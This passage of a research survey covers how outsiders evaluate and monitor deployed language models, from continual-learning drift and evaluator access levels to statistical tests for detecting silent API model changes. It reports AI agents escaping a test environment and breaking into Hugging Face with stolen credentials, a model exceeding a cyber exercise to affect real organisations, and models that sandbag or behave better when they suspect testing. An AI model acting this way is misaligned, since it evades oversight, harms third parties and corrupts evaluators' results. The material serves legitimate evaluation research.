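Bakman and colleagues created this weakness deliberately and do not claim that normal training produces it. Their fragile language models also did not give exactly the same answers as the originals, so a sufficiently thorough test might have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues conclude in a short abstract of the work that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after updating. Simulated histories let evaluators examine behaviour after updating, but only for the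 updates they think to try.

### Making learning systems easier to predict

Developers could also choose learning methods that are easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive update rules, which bring any two states closer together when they receive the same inputs. If the gap shrinks by 10% each session, about a tenth of it is left after 22 sessions. Small measurement errors therefore fade, and copies with the same inputs can't settle into different end states. But the effects of early experience fade too, including useful ones, and it is unclear how much a system could learn under such a rule.

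Another option is to limit how much experience a copy accumulates, so that the monitor can still forecast its behavior reliably. Developers could also add circuit-breakers, which pause learning or restore an earlier state when forecasts become unreliable. These are relatively easy to add to a system that learns by writing notes. But a circuit-breaker works only if the monitor detects the problem, and a copy that has settled into an undiscovered bad state might look very predictable.

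When a system directs its own learning, its goal also affects how it will behave later. Rewarding curiosity leads the system into states that tests might otherwise miss, but makes it more sensitive to small differences. A system rewarded for avoiding surprises is more stable but may get stuck.

Fazl Barez, a co-author of the paper, had suggested other safeguards in an earlier article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One is a limit on drift, which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moved too far from the tested version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* supports the general idea, arguing that the risks are much more severe when drift is unlimited and nobody can read what the system has learned.

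Drift is hard to measure. The distance between the old and new weights is a poor measure, since a single training step broke the fragile models. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, by researchers at the group Aether, suggests comparing outputs instead. As the learning model writes, the system would add up how far the model's next-token probabilities diverge from the tested version's. If the total passed a threshold, the tested version would take over. This tracks behavior more directly, although a harmful action may take only a few unusual tokens, which might not push the total past the threshold.

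Barez also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a model learned during deployment. These would help investigators trace the cause of a failure and could provide realistic histories for training a monitor, but they are not a way to predict the model's later behavior on their own.

Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the system and limit learning to a separate part. Current models lack this separation because the same weights hold both skills and refusals. Even separation may not be enough, since agents with frozen weights became less safe in the earlier memory experiments.

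Barez's most ambitious suggestion is to monitor the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour. If researchers knew which 50 features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of testing an endless range of prompts. They might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. Barez acknowledges that the tools for this do not yet exist. Model diffing is a first step, but its dictionaries go out of date as a model trains. A model could also learn to bypass a refusal mechanism that still looked intact.

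The Aether researchers would prefer systems to store what they learn as plain text that people can read, edit and undo. This would make mistakes much easier to reverse but not necessarily easier to predict, because the lessons that made agents less safe in the earlier experiments were readable and looked harmless. The researchers say they haven't thought enough about whether evaluators can get around chaos and multiple end states.

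### Objections to the proposal

Some critics may think that any general-purpose learning system will be chaotic or have undiscovered end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only evidence from real systems can settle this. That is a good reason to run the experiments, but by their own argument the experiments could only prove the critics right, not wrong, which would take a mathematical guarantee about the update rule.

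Another objection is that existing output filters are sufficient. The reply is that a learning system may develop abilities that filters miss or detect too late, though the strength of this reply depends on the type of harm. A filter that recognises instructions for making a weapon can block them however the system learned to write them, but it is unlikely to flag an unjustified refund, because the message granting it looks normal.

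Developers already attack and fine-tune models before release to find out what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that current practice leaves out information about how each copy is later used, which is a strong argument for predictive monitors. Simulated histories add less to current practice, since they mostly extend existing tests over a longer period.

Finally, customers build their own agents around a model, and nobody can test all of those in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this and say their approach is compatible with it, but a provider's simulations would still not cover a memory system that a customer added afterwards.

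### Who could make the forecasts

A monitor needs to know a copy's current state. Outside evaluators have that state when they store the conversation or notes themselves, so they could run simulated histories on closed models today. They could also apply Bigelow and colleagues' formula to learning in context, estimating the probability of each answer by asking the model the same question many times.

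If the provider stores the memory or updates the weights, only the provider has the system's full state. The provider also has the records of real use that would make simulated users realistic. Outsiders could still use many accounts to find some of the profiles the system can reach, but they would need the provider's help to forecast what would happen to a particular customer's copy.

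## What closed models withhold from outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI often let a few outside organisations test a major model before release, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, an independent non-profit evaluator. Most evaluators have only an ordinary user's access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found, and the developer decides who gets more.

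### What each restriction prevents

Without access to a model's weights and activations, outsiders cannot run most of the model-diffing methods described earlier. They also cannot use probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, to look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Such methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour in open-weight models. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), no outside evaluator appeared to have tried them on a closed model by January 2026.

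Log probabilities matter most for rare answers. The chance that a model gives a particular answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, so

log p(answer) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

If the provider returns log probabilities for a text of the evaluator's choosing, one pass through the model gives the probability of a particular answer. Otherwise the evaluator has to estimate it by asking the question repeatedly. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries, they need about 30,000 samples, which takes ten hours per question at 50 requests a minute. Log probabilities help less with models that reason at length before answering, because the answer then depends on which reasoning the model happened to produce.

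Many providers show customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning, or none of it. When a model fails a test, an evaluator who can read the full reasoning has a better chance of telling whether the model lacked the skill, declined the task or deliberately underperformed.

Fine-tuning lets evaluators test what a model can do once its tendency to refuse has been trained away, which gives a more reliable upper limit on its abilities. It is also the closest an outsider can get to testing an update before it happens, and it could have identified the fragile models described earlier.

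When the public product scores low on dangerous questions, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked its answers. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the filter. Providers can switch the filters off for a test, or supply a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills that AISI ran with the filters off. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A tester with only the filtered product might not have seen any of these actions.

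Training data would show whether a model had been trained on the test questions. Without it, evaluators struggle to distinguish a skill from a memorised answer. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more than an outline of its training data, such as which topics it had left out. Brundage and colleagues report that companies also often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, so a new version may beat the old one on a private test simply because it was trained on the questions.

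### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort these permissions into three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, full reasoning, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
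| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters | Make-up of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

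The levels correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but also cover the information and time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers. This is their interpretation, and they acknowledge that the code allows others.

AL1 is meant to be the minimum, but it gives evaluators more than they usually get, especially more time. It is suggested for minor updates, so the developer has to know which updates are minor, and OpenAI misjudged this with GPT-4o in April 2025. AL1 would have been enough to test that update for flattery.

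Generous access in one area only partly makes up for limits in another. Log probabilities can save evaluators time by reducing the number of samples they need, but a hidden trigger is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data. And a team with one week can't make much use of thousands of pages of internal documents.

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. At the first of their four assurance levels, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to run such an audit. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out evaluations and so might gain from more of them, but evaluators' own reports also show this dependence on company information.

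### Time before release

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had far less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues give the figure as under a week in one passage and one week in another. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they rarely have time to design a new test, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat a run that went wrong.

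METR's reports on three versions of Claude Mythos show what access evaluators were getting in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the API. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks. Extra days with the model would have helped only if METR had used them to write new tests.

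METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. That is half the time in the EU code, but access to the reasoning was an improvement, since Brundage and colleagues had written in January that evaluators rarely if ever received it. METR's own tests only supplemented its assessment, which rested mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

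Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes METR's external testing as consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both judgements drew on many of the same numbers. METR was not paid, and it approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it.

In its report on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, 47 days before the release, and says it tested an early snapshot. Early testing gives a developer time to act on the findings, but the model may change before release. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about the 20-day window. METR refers readers who want a broader picture to a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which used much more internal information.

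### Obstacles during a test

Access can also fail while a test is running. Brundage and colleagues list bugs that appear only after hours of work, very large models that time out, and rate limits too low for evaluators to collect a proper sample. Providers introduce new reasoning settings without warning, which can break a test's assumptions. When their servers are overloaded, some providers quietly substitute a weaker or quantized model.

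Providers also update models in the middle of evaluations. Suppose a model scores 80% on the first half of a test and its replacement scores 70% on the second half. The evaluator reports 75%, which describes neither model. To detect such changes, an evaluator can randomize the question order and repeat some early questions at the end, but could still miss a small change.

The list is based partly on first-hand experience and gives no frequencies, so it is unclear how often such failures spoil a published result. Evaluators often cannot tell either, because they have no sure way to confirm that the model has stayed the same.

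### Contracts and accounts

Even an evaluator who needs only the public API has to accept the provider's terms. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine providers for a wider scorecard on disclosure and found that six restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and those restrictions might also cover benchmarking.

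The count of six therefore includes one explicit restriction and five terms that could be interpreted as restrictions. A university that measures refusal rates is not building a rival chatbot, so it would have a reasonable case that most of these terms allow its work. It might still prefer to avoid a legal dispute with a large company.

Companies do enforce such clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under one, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI sells a competing product, so this is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat an academic. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models by agreement, so even direct rivals can get permission to run tests.

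Restrictions on what users may ask for affect a different set of tests. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibit abuse of the platform, which often includes getting round a model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit research into how easily those safeguards break, whether or not the researchers call it red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults).

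Anthropic's terms also affect psychological research. They ban systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and their rules on deceptive techniques make it unclear whether experiments may mislead participants. OpenAI requires its approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. They studied documents and did not interview researchers, so they can show what the terms appear to forbid but not how many studies the terms have stopped.

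Account suspension is probably a more common worry than a lawsuit. Automated abuse detectors can easily confuse someone who is testing whether a model gives harmful answers with someone who wants those answers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules, and would protect those people's accounts from suspension.

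Since then, the clearest progress has been in access by invitation, as with METR and AISI, but researchers were still asking for general protection in 2026. Davidson and colleagues want a standard "Research Use" addendum permitting genuine research with ethical oversight. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for non-commercial testers who publish their methods and notify the provider. Brundage and colleagues would make protection depend on following established good practice, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. A company's promise is quicker to arrange than a law, but the company can withdraw it when it next revises its terms.

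### Models for approved users

Some models are not sold openly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply through a verification programme.

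An evaluator without approval can still learn a lot about Mythos by testing Fable on ordinary coding or conversation, because the two have the same weights. Fable is least informative on the restricted subjects. Anthropic acknowledges in the version 5.1 card that Fable's filters block some harmless requests out of caution, so a low score on those subjects partly reflects the filters.

The two programmes are for people who want to use the model's skills, so a researcher who wants to study whether Mythos deceives its users does not obviously fit either. Choosing whom to approve also gives the company some influence over who checks its claims, although the company has good reason to vet people before giving them a model with strong hacking abilities.

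### Models that recognise tests

Even with full access to a model, evaluators may find that it behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes two ways this can mislead them. The model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may act more cooperative than it is. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the second becomes harder to detect as models get better at concealment.

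AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, instead measures the share of audit transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The equivalent figures were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

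A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, so the 96% does not mean AISI's results were wrong. The 43% is more worrying because it connects the suspicion to the model's behavior. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the other safety results.

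A new version of a model can look safer than the old one just because it recognises more tests. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% otherwise. If the old version recognises half of the tests, it will misbehave in 6% of them. If an update raises recognition to 90%, that rate falls to 2.8%, though customers would see no change.

Outside evaluators can search a model's visible reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may recognise a possible test without mentioning it. Anthropic produced its 43% figure with tools that read the model's internals. An evaluator with access to activations could also use steering to suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changed. Test recognition is therefore one of the better arguments for white-box access.

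### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the company's employees to explain what they are looking at. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

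On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

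Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason and gave no further details, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

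The public statements do not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the information involved, and a company can invite evaluators in and still have legitimate rules about what staff may share. The researchers fear that communications about the firings have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other employees now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions, outsiders will learn less, whatever the reason for the firings. The letter urges OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Written rules on what staff may tell these monitors would help both sides.

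### Why companies hold back

Charnock and colleagues take the companies' concerns, including theft, seriously. Log probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions because the model computes the scores for all possible tokens by multiplying one list of activations by a fixed matrix. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent directions as that list has numbers, however many tokens there are, and an outsider with enough scores can count those directions. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in some circumstances might let someone reconstruct part of the weights.

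Another concern is that an evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or that a leaked report on weaknesses in the filters would help other attackers. The AISI incident shows that testing can also cause harm by accident, even when a government body does it. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they select training data. An evaluator who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

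Most of the proposed safeguards come from other industries. Evaluators can sign non-disclosure agreements, work on the company's premises, and use temporary accounts that expire and record everything the evaluators do. Different people can handle different secrets, so no one sees them all. A provider can also offer white-box tools through an API, which lets evaluators read or alter activations while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs may eventually allow more access.

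Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is already within reach. This seems right for fine-tuning and log probabilities, which companies have offered to outsiders before. The case for AL3 is less certain, because it relies on analogies with financial and medical inspections, and a company cannot take back stolen weights. The best evidence would be a small trial on a closed model.

Staff time may be the hardest objection to answer for models that change often. Staff have to prepare each version, set up accounts and answer questions. METR published its reports on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 69 days apart, so a 20-business-day test of each version would take about 40% of the time between them. Cursor's Composer changes too often for such tests to keep up. A permanent contact person and standard contracts would reduce the work, and evaluators with standing access would not have to negotiate again for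 every release.

Brundage and colleagues would save the deepest audits for things that change slowly, such as how a company manages risk, and add reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated checks would monitor the API in between. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

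## Detecting model changes through an API

An outsider with only API access can look for changes in a model by sending it the same prompts on different dates and comparing the answers. The best-known attempt dates from 2023, when many GPT-4 users had become convinced that the model was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, a weaker OpenAI model.

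The researchers first asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, a result reported to general readers in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Critics then pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would get full marks. When the critics tested 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Both versions usually skipped the divisions needed to find out.

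Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to a later version of the study. Between the March and June versions of the models, GPT-4's accuracy on the new set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so its accuracy was close to chance. But the March version's 84% is not good evidence of mathematical skill. That version recognised about 70% of the composite numbers, and about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range tested can be recognised from their last digit, because they end in an even digit or a 5. The critics had left out numbers with small factors to prevent this shortcut.

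The coding results depended on formatting. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share had instead risen from 52% to 70%. The code had improved, but customers' software that ran the answers directly would have broken.

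The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed a lot in three months, but poor evidence that it lost ability. It was also an easy case, because OpenAI had labelled the two snapshots, so everyone knew they were different. To detect an unannounced change, an evaluator first has to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did, so most of the 27% was a real difference between the versions.

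### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the service picks each token at random. If zᵢ is the model's logit, or raw score, for token i, the probability of picking that token is

p(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of 1, unlikely tokens appear now and then. As T approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token almost every time.

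Even at temperature zero, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect how the chips round numbers during the calculation. The service may also send two identical requests to different kinds of chip. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages. An evaluator who treated any difference as a change to the model would therefore get constant false alarms.

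To check whether a model has changed, an evaluator can test whether its old and new outputs come from the same probability distribution. This is called a two-sample test. The evaluator assumes that P, the distribution of the old answers, equals Q, the distribution of the new ones, and checks how surprising the data would be if that were true.

A permutation test is a simple way to detect a change in a model. Suppose an evaluator takes five measurements in March and five in April, expecting an increase, and every April measurement is higher than every March one. If the model has not changed, the dates don't affect the measurements, so each of the 252 ways to split the ten measurements into two groups of five is equally likely. Only one split puts the five highest in April, so the p-value, the probability of this result by chance, is 1/252, or about 0.4%. If the evaluator had been testing for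 a change in either direction, the p-value would be twice as large.

### Comparing whole answers

Text has to become a number before anyone can run such a test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E k(x,x′) + E k(y,y′) − 2E k(x,y).

Here x and x′ are two old answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two new ones, E means the average, and k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues used a simple k that counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If two old answers match at 20 positions on average, two new answers also match at 20, but an old and a new answer match at only 16, the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8. If the model has not changed, old and new answers should resemble each other as much as answers from the same date do, so the result should be close to zero. A permutation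 test shows whether 8 is unusually large by repeatedly shuffling the old and new answers together and recalculating the result.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, ten times each. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% across several quantized versions and one that added a hidden statistical mark to its text.

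Those simulations compared tokens, but many APIs return only text. When the test compared characters instead, it still always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, but it detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, hardly more than the false alarm rate. It always detected when a model from another family replaced the original, and it detected replacement by a closely related model about three-quarters of the time.

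The test also detected 42 steps of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test passages were encyclopaedia text. This is encouraging for outsiders, who usually do not know what an update was about.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Meta Llama models from one of nine companies. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers also looked less varied, so the cause may have been the sampling settings rather than the weights. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that Together did not know about the work before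 publication.

Gao and colleagues could use Llama's public weights as a trusted reference. A closed model has no public weights, so an evaluator has to compare its answers with ones saved earlier. This can show whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the right model to begin with. For checking a reseller, the official API can also serve as the reference, and *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study of unofficial resellers, uses it this way for commercial models. To test the method, the researchers built services that imitated the substitutions they suspected, such as selling GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, as GPT-5.

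### Ranking answers against a local copy

An evaluator who has the weights of the model a company claims to serve can run that model themselves and learn far more from each paid request. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the API once and to their own copy of the model 100 times.

They then use their copy to score how unexpected each answer is. At every token, the copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the API's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 local answers, its position is 0.30. If the API serves the same model as the copy, the positions over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to write answers that are unlikely under the copy, so the positions bunch together. A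 standard test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

An audit by Zhu and colleagues uses 100 API requests and 10,000 locally generated answers, so it works only for open-weight models. It can use ordinary user questions, and it works well when a service sends only some of its traffic to a cheaper model. Its statistical power, averaged over every share of substituted traffic from none to all, ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models and from 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions. A test that detected nothing would score about 0.05. The audit also detected fine-tuning within one pass through 500 training examples.

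The method beat the maximum mean discrepancy in most comparisons with the same number of API requests, though it had the advantage of many more local answers. On live services, it detected a difference from the local copy for Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita, but no significant difference for Gemma 2 9B at Nebius or Mistral 7B at Hugging Face.

The Mistral result shows that formatting can still distort a test's results years after the GPT-4 dispute. The character-matching test flagged Hugging Face's service every time. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they put the space back, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

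### One token in, one token out

Running these tests every hour is expensive. One project, DailyBench, ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method for services that return log probabilities.

An evaluator can check for model changes by sending the letter "x" to the API, requesting one token of output, and recording the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20. After repeating this several times on each date, the evaluator averages the log probability of each token, takes the absolute difference between the old and new averages, and averages these differences over all the tokens. A permutation test gives the p-value for the result. The method works because training or quantizing a model usually changes nearly all its weights, which slightly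 alters its predictions even for a meaningless prompt.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned the models for different lengths of time, deleted some of the weights, or added random noise. The table compares three methods by their AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

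| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The uncertainty ranges for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest overall advantage of log probability tracking is its lower cost. But it did much better on the smallest changes. It could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. Every method had more difficulty detecting fine-tuning that adds a small set of extra weights. In one model, a single step of this kind moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

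Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes and the 14 from xAI showed one. At the study's average rate, those 33 endpoints would have had about eight changes. These closed models may have been more stable, or their changes may have been too small to count, since the researchers recorded only very large shifts.

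This method works only if the provider returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, and only 23% returned them.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, black-box border input tracking (B3IT), that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. A border input is a prompt for which the model gives two next tokens almost equal probability.

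If the two tokens' logits differ by g and no other token is close, the probability of choosing the one with the higher logit at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)). With an exact tie, g is zero and each token appears half the time. If an update then changes g to 0.05, the favoured token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 51%, and the evaluator would need thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to more than 99%, and a few answers are enough.

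Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, small changes to the weights in almost any direction become steadily easier to detect if the top tokens are tied. If one token is clearly ahead, small changes become almost impossible to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after the update. Exact ties should never happen in theory, but rounding and ordinary variation in the service make many prompts behave as if their top tokens were tied.

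To find such prompts, the evaluator sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose first token varies. They pick five of these, record 50 answers to each as a reference, and collect three new answers to each at every later check. Even if the model has not changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would be unreliable. The chance that all five do so is about 0.1%.

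Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices and detect model changes with an AUC of 0.9. The best earlier method that used only text needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. In January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers could have learned of the change from the changelog, but Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that applications already using the old name were switched automatically.

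It is less clear how well B3IT works on the most capable closed models. In a wider search, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 endpoints, but they had excluded any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. GPT-4.1 costs about 15 times that. The method also requires access to the first word the model writes. It failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and the services for many leading closed models also hide at least part of it.

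### Monitoring many services for a long time

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when an evaluator runs many tests. An evaluator who tests 100 services every day runs 36,500 tests a year. With a false alarm rate of 1%, about 365 of them will indicate a change even if no provider has changed anything.

To expect only one false alarm a year, the evaluator would have to ignore any result with a p-value above 1/36,500. The earlier test with five old and five new measurements cannot meet that threshold because its smallest possible p-value is 1/252. With nine of each, completely separated measurements give a p-value of 1/48,620, which is small enough. A stricter threshold therefore requires more data, which takes time to collect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as this trade-off between false alarms and delay, which engineers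 have studied in other systems since the 1950s.

The two studies led by Chauvin used deliberately strict rules for live services. For log probabilities, a shift had to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. For border inputs, the old behaviour had to last at least four days, followed by at least four days of the new behaviour. These rules make the reported changes more believable, but they miss short ones. The four-day rule would probably never flag a provider that used a cheaper model only during busy hours.

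*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, a system called Stability Monitor. It needs only text and uses the same prompts for every model, so nobody has to search for new prompts after a change. Each check uses 800 requests for a few tokens each, compared with 15 requests for B3IT. Checks typically run every few hours, and one every four hours would mean 4,800 requests a day for each endpoint. The paper gives no price.

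The system converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compares the old answers X with the new answers Y using the energy distance:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

This is similar to the maximum mean discrepancy, but it measures how far apart answers are instead of how alike they are. It is positive when old and new answers differ from each other more than answers from the same date do.

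Stability Monitor then combines the evidence from successive checks using statistics called e-values, which work like a gambler's winnings from betting that something has changed. If nothing has changed, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. An evaluator who raises an alarm at $100 can therefore keep checking indefinitely with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, whereas with repeated separate tests that chance grows with each test.

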